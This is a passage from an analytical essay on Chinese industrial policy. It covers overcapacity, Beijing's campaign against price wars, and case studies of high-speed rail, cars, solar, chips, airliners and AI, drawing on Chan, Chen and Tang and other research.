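Failed firms also find it harder to close because, as the Lowy Institute notes, bankruptcy requires the consent of local governments and state-owned banks, which often refuse to accept losses. When Beijing does intervene, it may close the wrong firms. In August 2010 the industry ministry gave 2,087 companies in 18 sectors until the end of September to eliminate outdated capacity. Branstetter and Li say the government often orders cuts without considering which producers have the highest costs, and has increasingly favoured state-owned firms. In shipbuilding, where state support came to about 550 billion yuan, officials closed efficient yards and protected less efficient state-owned ones. The surviving yards' profits did not cover the cost of so many yards opening and closing.

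Local governments may delay failure for years, but Chinese firms do sometimes close in large numbers. The East is Read's *Chinese government and overcapacity*, which defends Beijing's record, describes a campaign in the late 1990s to cut the number of textile spindles, after which the industry became fairly stable and competitive. In 2022, 5,746 chip-related companies left the market amid a corruption scandal and new American export controls.

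Bubbles can also leave something useful behind, as the internet boom left fibre-optic cable. The Chinese equivalent would be gains to firms that received no subsidy, which studies of individual companies can easily miss. For example, if support for batteries helped every carmaker, comparing subsidised and unsubsidised carmakers would show no difference.

Such gains exist in some cases, but so do losses. *Industrial Policies and Firm Performance* (Machado Parente, Baquie and colleagues, 2025), a study across many countries, found that firms tended to do better when governments protected their suppliers' industries and worse when governments protected their customers' industries. Within China, a study of 1998 to 2007 found that subsidies made the firms that received them more productive but harmed unsubsidised firms in the same cluster, and the harm tended to be larger than the gain. Firm-level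 studies may therefore understate what the policies achieved, but there is not yet good reason to assume that the gains they miss exceed the costs.

Branstetter and Li think the benefits may outweigh the costs for electric cars, but they advise waiting to judge until most of the new entrants have failed.

### The campaign against involution

Beijing began its current campaign against involution in July 2025. Cheng and Ooi write in *Involution or evolution* that China's top leaders called for an end to excessive competition after BYD slashed its prices on 23 May. The government also proposed the first revision of its Pricing Law since 1998, to strengthen its powers against unfair pricing. Antonia Hmaidi, an analyst at MERICS, a German research institute on China, doubted that this would achieve much. She said in the newspaper report *China warns EV makers to stop price-cutting to protect the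 economy* that "no one's been really punished for investing too much in strategic priorities".

In February 2026 the market regulator issued pricing rules for the car industry that prohibit false promotions and dumping below cost but allow ordinary discounts. Carmakers soon found other ways to compete. By November several brands had roughly halved the down payment on five-year interest-free loans while barely changing their list prices, according to *Why is the car price war still escalating?* from the Chinese motoring blog Xicheri (2026). In October four government departments summoned more than 30 carmakers and again told them to resist "irrational competition" (Liao 2026, *China urges automakers to resist irrational competition, ensure product safety*).

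Shu (2026) is more positive in *China's auto supply chain shifts from price wars to value competition*, reporting that the price war is cooling and that parts suppliers face less pressure on their margins. This may be true of open price cuts, but profit margins across the industry are lower than when the campaign began. Higher costs and weak demand explain some of the decline, so lower margins don't prove that the campaign had no effect, but it has not restored profits.

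There has been more progress in solar. In August 2026 eight large polysilicon producers publicly pledged not to sell below a cost benchmark (Zhang, 2026, *Eight major polysilicon producers in China pledge to avoid below-cost sales*). Prices recovered somewhat that month, and five of the six large manufacturers that Lu examined lost less in the third quarter than in the second. But polysilicon stocks still rose over October.

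A minimum price also does not remove surplus factories. It can even give owners a reason to keep idle plants, since each sale will bring in more if demand recovers. New national standards on energy use, which take effect in January 2027, could do more to reduce capacity because manufacturers expect them to force inefficient plants to close. The standards will be a better test of whether Beijing can remove capacity or only slow the fall in prices.

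The campaign also conflicts with Beijing's other aims, which fits Chan's image of the two pedals. China Leadership Monitor attributes the campaign's difficulties to the government attacking excessive investment while still pursuing growth targets and industrial expansion. In May 2026, Rhodium Group's *China's Next-Generation Industrial Policy* found that Beijing was "doubling down" on industrial policy and extending it across every stage of production.

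### Foreign producers

Many Chinese firms look abroad when they cannot earn enough at home. Chan gives the example of BYD, which has suffered in the domestic price war and now seems to believe its future depends on the world market. China's trade surplus reached a record $1.2 trillion in 2025, more than 6 percent of its GDP, according to *China's Trade Dominance and the Role of Industrial Policies* (de Soyres, Fisgin and colleagues, 2026). Overcapacity is one cause of the surplus. Another is that Chinese households and firms buy relatively little from abroad, and Chan notes that the state's industrial tools do not create domestic demand.

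Foreign buyers benefit from this. Trade economists showed in the 1980s that if a subsidy attracts too many firms, the gains can go to other countries, which get cheaper goods while the subsidising government pays. But foreign manufacturers lose sales at home and in export markets, as The Overshoot (2026) points out. Much of the growth in Chinese shipbuilding, for example, came from taking business away from yards in Japan and South Korea.

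Chinese officials and their advisers tend to see the problem differently. In July 2026, while the United States was investigating Chinese trade practices, the Ministry of Commerce published a paper defending the country's industry, according to FDD's *China Rejects Overproduction Allegations Amidst Greater Trade Scrutiny* (2026). A month earlier, Huang Yiping, an economist who advises China's central bank, said the imbalance was becoming a bigger problem because other countries were struggling to adjust, according to the South China Morning Post's *What fuels global trade imbalances*. Huang is much more critical of domestic policy. He thinks local governments make overcapacity worse and Beijing should judge officials by consumption, incomes and jobs instead of GDP alone, according to a summary in The East is Read's *Huang Yiping*.

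Chan told The Wire China that Beijing has a "tin ear" for other countries' concerns about trade. Its leaders regard affordable Chinese goods as good for everyone, and he agrees this is partly true for the people who buy them. But foreign governments also have to answer to workers and manufacturers, and tariffs have been rising in countries such as Brazil and Indonesia as well as in the West. He thinks Chinese companies could ease the conflict by building factories abroad on the terms he recommends to host countries.

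Beijing has since become somewhat more attentive. In September 2026, three regulators told carmakers to avoid sharp price swings in foreign markets and comply more closely with local rules (Yu 2026, *Beijing Tells Carmakers to Curb Price Wars, Strengthen Overseas Compliance*). But Zhai (2026) argues in *Zombie Automakers Are Fueling China's Export Chaos* that the price war starts at home, where local governments protect their own carmakers. As long as that protection continues, carmakers will still have surplus cars to sell abroad.

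## Why similar methods succeed in some industries and fail in others

China's car industry depended on foreign designs for its first decades of state support, but it now builds far more vehicles than it can sell at home. China's aircraft industry has also had decades of support but still delivers few airliners.

| Industry | Main tools | Result so far | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-speed rail | A single state buyer, joint ventures, research funds | Largest network in the world, strong train maker | Bargaining power over foreign firms |
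| Petrol cars | Joint ventures | High output, few strong Chinese brands | Foreign firms kept the best engine technology |
| Electric cars | Subsidies, public purchases, driving rules, research | World leader with thin profits | New technology and existing suppliers |
| Solar | Local backing, state loans, support for home demand | World leader with heavy losses | A quick change of strategy when exports fell |
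| Chips | Joint ventures, investment funds, recruitment from rivals | Growth in older types, still behind in advanced ones | A moving frontier and limits on buying machines |
| Airliners | State manufacturer, research, political backing | Few deliveries, Western parts | Slow learning and strict safety rules |

### High-speed rail: one buyer

Before 2004, Chinese factories could not build trains that ran faster than 200 kilometres an hour. Chan (2025) told the commission that the Ministry of Railways arranged joint ventures between Chinese train makers and foreign ones, such as Siemens and Alstom. This was the usual arrangement, in which foreign companies shared technology in return for access to the Chinese market.

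Chen and Tang (2025), in *When China’s Industrial Policy Works — and When It Doesn’t*, explain how the railway ministry got good terms from foreign train makers. In 2005 it took purchasing away from the regional railway bureaus, so foreign makers had only one customer in China. It bought only from joint ventures and refused to pay if the Chinese partner had not learned the technology. German, Japanese and French companies competed hard for the orders. In the Siemens deal, the price of a train fell from 350 million yuan to 250 million, and the technology fee fell from 390 million euros to 80 million.

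The ministry then made three Chinese manufacturers compete on technical performance, but more or less guaranteed them a net profit margin of about 15 percent so they could afford research. This is close to Chan's "managed competition", and it worked because the ministry controlled the orders. Local rivalry helped even here. The ministry built lines first for the provinces that paid first, and raised more than 1.4 trillion yuan that way.

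By 2022 China had about 61 percent of the world's high-speed track. Beijing had merged its train makers into one company, CRRC, which became such a strong competitor that Siemens and Alstom tried to merge their train businesses.

### Petrol cars: volume without engines

China's state carmakers began in the 1950s with Soviet help and produced very few cars. From 1984 Beijing turned to joint ventures, and by 2000 there were more than 70 making cars and over 500 making parts. These ventures eventually made China the world's largest car producer. But Chinese firms still could not match foreign engines, and foreign companies accounted for about 80 percent of the value of engines made in China between 2004 and 2013. Chan told Manie that foreign partners were never going to give away "the crown jewels".

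Chen and Tang blame the lack of a strong agency. Responsibility for the car industry passed from a trade association to a state company and then to ministry departments too junior to overrule local governments. Beijing wanted a few large producers, but cities kept founding their own, and China had roughly 120 carmakers between 1994 and 2014. They competed for foreign technology, which let foreign firms set the terms. In 2001, 60 percent of the carmakers produced fewer than 5,000 vehicles a year, too few to pay for much research.

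Wuhu, in Anhui, was one of the cities that ignored Beijing, and it set up Chery in secret. Chen and Tang treat this as an example of what went wrong, while Chan thinks outsiders such as Chery and Geely brought energy to a slow industry. Both have a point. Outsiders made most of the roughly 300,000 vehicles China exported in 2015, so they did better than the joint ventures at building independent brands. But they mostly sold cheap cars with dated technology in countries such as Russia and Iran. A ministry with the power to get better engines out of Volkswagen might also have had the power to close Geely.

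### Electric cars: a way around the engine

In 2007 Wan Gang, a former Audi engineer, became minister of science and technology and led a campaign for electric vehicles. A battery-powered car has no petrol engine, so foreign firms' long experience with engines mattered much less. Chinese business people call this "overtaking on the curve", because a driver who cannot pass on the straight may be able to pass at a bend.

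The government did not know which vehicle technology would win, so it supported batteries, hybrids and hydrogen fuel cells together. Many people in China doubted that the bet would pay off, but Chan says the government persisted in large part because it worried about imported oil. CSIS estimates that the industry received at least $230 billion in state support between 2008 and 2023. By early 2025, electric and hybrid vehicles made up more than half of new car purchases in China, far above recent official projections. The size of that forecasting error suggests that the government was probably not following a precise master plan.

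Chan also credits the links between industries, which he calls overlapping industrial ecosystems. In *China's overlapping tech-industrial ecosystems*, a newsletter essay from January 2025, he likens industrial policy to a jigsaw puzzle that gets easier as more pieces are in place.

Electric carmakers could buy screens and control systems from companies that supplied phone makers, and brakes and seats from companies that supplied petrol carmakers. The electric carmakers in turn became a large domestic market for Chinese makers of lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance. Know-how also moved between industries. A company that can make inverters, which convert electric current, can use that skill in solar power, cars and railways. Battery makers could spread their costs over phones, cars and energy storage. As car sales grew, they gained experience and supplied batteries more cheaply. Chan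 calls this process, in which industries help each other grow, "industrial coevolution".

This also makes the petrol-car policy look better. Chen and Tang call it a "dismal failure", which is fair if the aim was to produce advanced Chinese petrol cars. But it left behind a large network of parts makers that electric carmakers later used. Judging an industrial policy only by its original target can miss this kind of benefit.

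Strong related industries evidently aren't enough. Japan also had excellent battery, electronics and car companies, yet its carmakers were slow to switch to fully electric cars. They had profitable petrol and hybrid cars to protect, while Chinese firms had little to lose and Beijing was pushing them to switch. Links between industries can also do harm. Chan notes that Beijing may support a weak industry in ways that hurt connected ones, as when it presses carmakers to replace foreign chips with Chinese ones.

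### Solar: new customers at home

In the 1990s Germany and other European countries began to subsidise solar power. Equipment makers in Germany, Japan and the United States were selling complete production lines, with technical teams to help run them. Chinese firms such as Yingli and Suntech, backed by their local governments, could therefore enter the industry without inventing the machinery.

European governments cut their support for solar power after the 2008 financial crisis, and the United States and the European Union later put tariffs on Chinese solar panels. Beijing responded with loans, particularly from the state-owned China Development Bank, and policies to expand solar power at home. Chan uses this case to show how readily China changes strategy. It also shows that changing strategy is much easier when the factories already work, since these firms had lost their customers but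 could still make good panels.

### Chips: growth behind the frontier

China has tried many ways to build a chip industry. Hua Hong, founded in the 1990s, formed a joint venture with Japan's NEC. SMIC, now China's other main contract chipmaker, hired engineers from Taiwan's TSMC, the world leader. State investment funds followed from 2014, as did bankruptcies and frauds that led Beijing's planning agency to call the industry "chaotic".

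Progress has been faster in older kinds of chips. He Pengyu argues in *Why China Is Winning the Chip War Against the U.S* that China's expansion there has been a "game-changer" and could bring strategic autonomy. Chan, who wrote the introduction, sees a parallel with carmakers bypassing the petrol engine. The parallel is limited because cars use many older chips, and Chinese carmakers still depended heavily on foreign suppliers in early 2025.

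The most advanced chips are harder to make because foreign governments restrict exports of the machines needed to produce them. The Dutch company ASML makes the only commercial machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and it cannot sell them to China. Chinese factories have to print fine patterns in several passes on older equipment, which raises costs and ruins more chips. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of the newer machine, but Chan (2026) told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April that commercial use was probably years away. Chinese chip firms also have to catch up with leaders who keep improving, whereas the petrol engine was a mature technology.

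### Airliners: slow learning

China abandoned its first large airliner, the Y-10, and founded the state manufacturer COMAC in 2008. By early 2025, COMAC had delivered about 150 of its small regional jets, all but three of them to Chinese customers. The other three went to an Indonesian airline that China effectively owns, according to Aboulafia's testimony (2025). He still considers it an achievement that COMAC entered such an exclusive industry.

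COMAC's larger C919 competes with the Airbus A320 and Boeing 737. Global Times' *C919’s average daily flights per aircraft approaching Airbus A320’s level* (2026) reported that airlines had received only 43 by the end of September 2026, almost four years after the first delivery. Each aircraft averaged 3.2 flights a day, compared with 3.7 for the A320, so the planes seem to work reasonably well in service. COMAC has more trouble building them. CAPA's *What’s behind COMAC’s slowing pace of deliveries in 2026?* reported that its deliveries fell 35 percent in 2026 as trade tensions restricted access to Western engines and electronics.

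CSIS argues that the industry itself limits what the state can do. A carmaker can sell hundreds of thousands of vehicles, find faults and improve the next model quickly. An aircraft maker sells far fewer, must satisfy strict safety regulators, and needs engineering experience that takes decades to acquire. CSIS also blames the rigid hierarchies of the large state firms that dominate Chinese aviation.

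### Does success need a powerful agency?

Chen and Tang argue that industrial policy can succeed only with a "pilot agency", a lead body with enough power to coordinate ministries, local governments, firms and researchers. Rail fits this argument well, and Chan's account of rail differs little from theirs, since he also gives the railway ministry a central role.

Electric cars are a serious problem for the theory. They took off after a department of the industry ministry took charge of car policy in the years after 2008, even though Chen and Tang say this department was no more effective than its predecessors. Chen and Tang's case study covers only petrol cars, but they name BYD in their introduction as one of China's leading global companies and don't explain how it succeeded in such a badly coordinated industry.

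Wan Gang's science ministry organised research and pushed the technology, so Chen and Tang could reply that it was the lead agency. But cities bought the buses, offered the licence-plate exemptions and competed for factories. The industry also had far more firms than Chen and Tang think healthy. By their reasoning, this should have kept Chinese carmakers weak.

A lead agency probably matters most when the state is the main customer and a few foreign firms have the technology it wants. Chen and Tang say their finding applies more to industries with complex technology, high capital costs and few producers. Airliners fit that description, but central control has not been enough to ensure success there. MERICS (2023) found that China met "major hurdles" when it tried to repeat its high-speed rail method in aviation. Chen and Tang call a lead agency necessary but not sufficient, so the aviation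 case is consistent with their theory, though it makes the theory less useful for predicting success.

### The trouble with persistence

Chan told Manie that where Chinese industrial policy has worked, "it's because they stay consistent". But chips and passenger aircraft were on the 1978 list alongside solar power, so consistency alone cannot explain why some industries did better.

In his essay on the Five-Year Plans, Chan acknowledges that a technology may keep appearing in them because it is important, but also because China finds it hard to catch up, particularly in chips. A long record of support can therefore reflect either commitment or repeated failure.

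Persistent state support may still be necessary. Electric carmakers might not have survived the years of weak sales without it. The six cases here are not enough to show whether this is true, and Chan would need to check whether any industries that Beijing dropped prospered anyway.

His other explanations better account for the different results. China had bargaining power over train makers, and in cars it had a new technology to exploit and phone and battery companies ready to supply carmakers. But with five explanations and only six industries, at least one explanation will fit almost any result once it is known. "Readiness to change strategy" is especially hard to test, because any success can be credited to a timely change of course, and the state can always try something else after a failure.

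The US-China commission's *Interlocking Innovation Flywheels* (2025) has the same difficulty. It credits "comprehensive strategic planning, massive state funding, and adaptive implementation" with overcoming earlier failures, but airliners also had plenty of planning and money. Schindowski and colleagues say that systematic study of Chinese industrial policy is "still in its infancy", so there is little broader evidence for checking such explanations.

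Chan's account would be more useful if it were based on conditions that people can observe in advance. He gives two such conditions for technology deals, leverage over foreign firms and technical strength at home. The CSIS comparison adds two more: whether established firms are reluctant to adopt a new technology, and how quickly producers can learn from each version they sell.

Humanoid robots are a test of Chan's account, which suggests that China should do well in them. They share motors, batteries and sensors with electric cars, the market has no company with decades of dominance, and makers can revise a robot much faster than an airliner. Unitree, a Chinese company, said it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, but output is a poor measure of success when officials are eager to have robot factories. Repeat orders from unsubsidized customers would be much better evidence.

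### Artificial intelligence

Chan had already applied his ideas to a younger industry, AI, in a June 2025 RAND report. *Full Stack* (Chan, Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes state support for every stage of AI, from chips to applications, including research funding, help with recruiting talent, and subsidised computing. Chan and his colleagues thought private companies were responsible for most of the growth, but that state support had made the industry more competitive. They expected China to remain in "at least a close second place" behind the United States.

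The state also funds laboratories, including Peng Cheng Lab, which leads an effort to organise China's scarce computing power for training large AI models, according to MERICS's *China's AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization*. MERICS warns that without coordination, the wider building programme could fragment and waste money.

Local governments make this harder. China had built or announced more than 250 AI data centres by mid-2024, according to a research institute linked to the Chinese government, cited in *China AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) by SCSP and the private intelligence firm Strider. The two organisations identified projects with a combined projected capacity of more than 750 exaflops (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second), about seven times the national target for 2025. That total includes centres that may never open, so it is better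 evidence of local ambition than of usable computing power.

These are the "amateur hour" investments Chan complained about to The Wire China. They resemble the race to build car factories, except that surplus car plants add to a glut, while badly planned data centres tie up scarce advanced chips. Training a large model also takes thousands of chips working closely together, so many small centres are a poor substitute for one big one. Chen and Tang's case for central coordination is stronger here than for electric cars.

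The RAND forecast has held up so far. In April 2026, Chan told the House committee that the best Chinese models trailed American ones by several months or more. They were still some months behind in December, although the best models that anyone could download and run were Chinese. The forecast was cautious, since China was already second when the report appeared.

The state's contribution is harder to judge. In his April testimony, Chan attributed the small gap to more efficient models, smuggled chips, computing power rented abroad, distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one), and unnamed "other factors". None of the causes he names is a subsidy or a state laboratory. Money may also matter more than policy. Alibaba planned to spend more than $53 billion on AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

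Chinese chipmakers supplied 41 percent of China's AI chips in 2025, and Huawei supplied about half of those. Before 2023, the American company Nvidia held 90 percent or more of the market. But Washington restricted what Nvidia could sell in China, so Chinese firms gained customers without having to match its best products. Chan expects individual Chinese chips to remain well behind Nvidia's. Huawei compensates by linking many chips into one system, which uses more electricity for the same work.

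*Full Stack* identified American export controls as a bottleneck that state money would struggle to remove, and they still are. In April, Chan called advanced manufacturing capacity China's main near-term constraint. American Affairs (2026) describes making chip equipment at home as Beijing's top industrial policy priority. China can't trade market access for the best machines while foreign governments forbid their sale, so it has lost the leverage that worked well in rail.

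Chan thinks the controls may eventually speed up China's chip development, because Chinese AI companies now have a stronger reason to buy from domestic suppliers and help them improve. Huawei has taken the lead in coordinating chip factories and equipment makers, a role much like the one the railway ministry once had. But the ministry could make its suppliers learn from the world's best train makers, while Huawei's partners have to work out much of the technology themselves.
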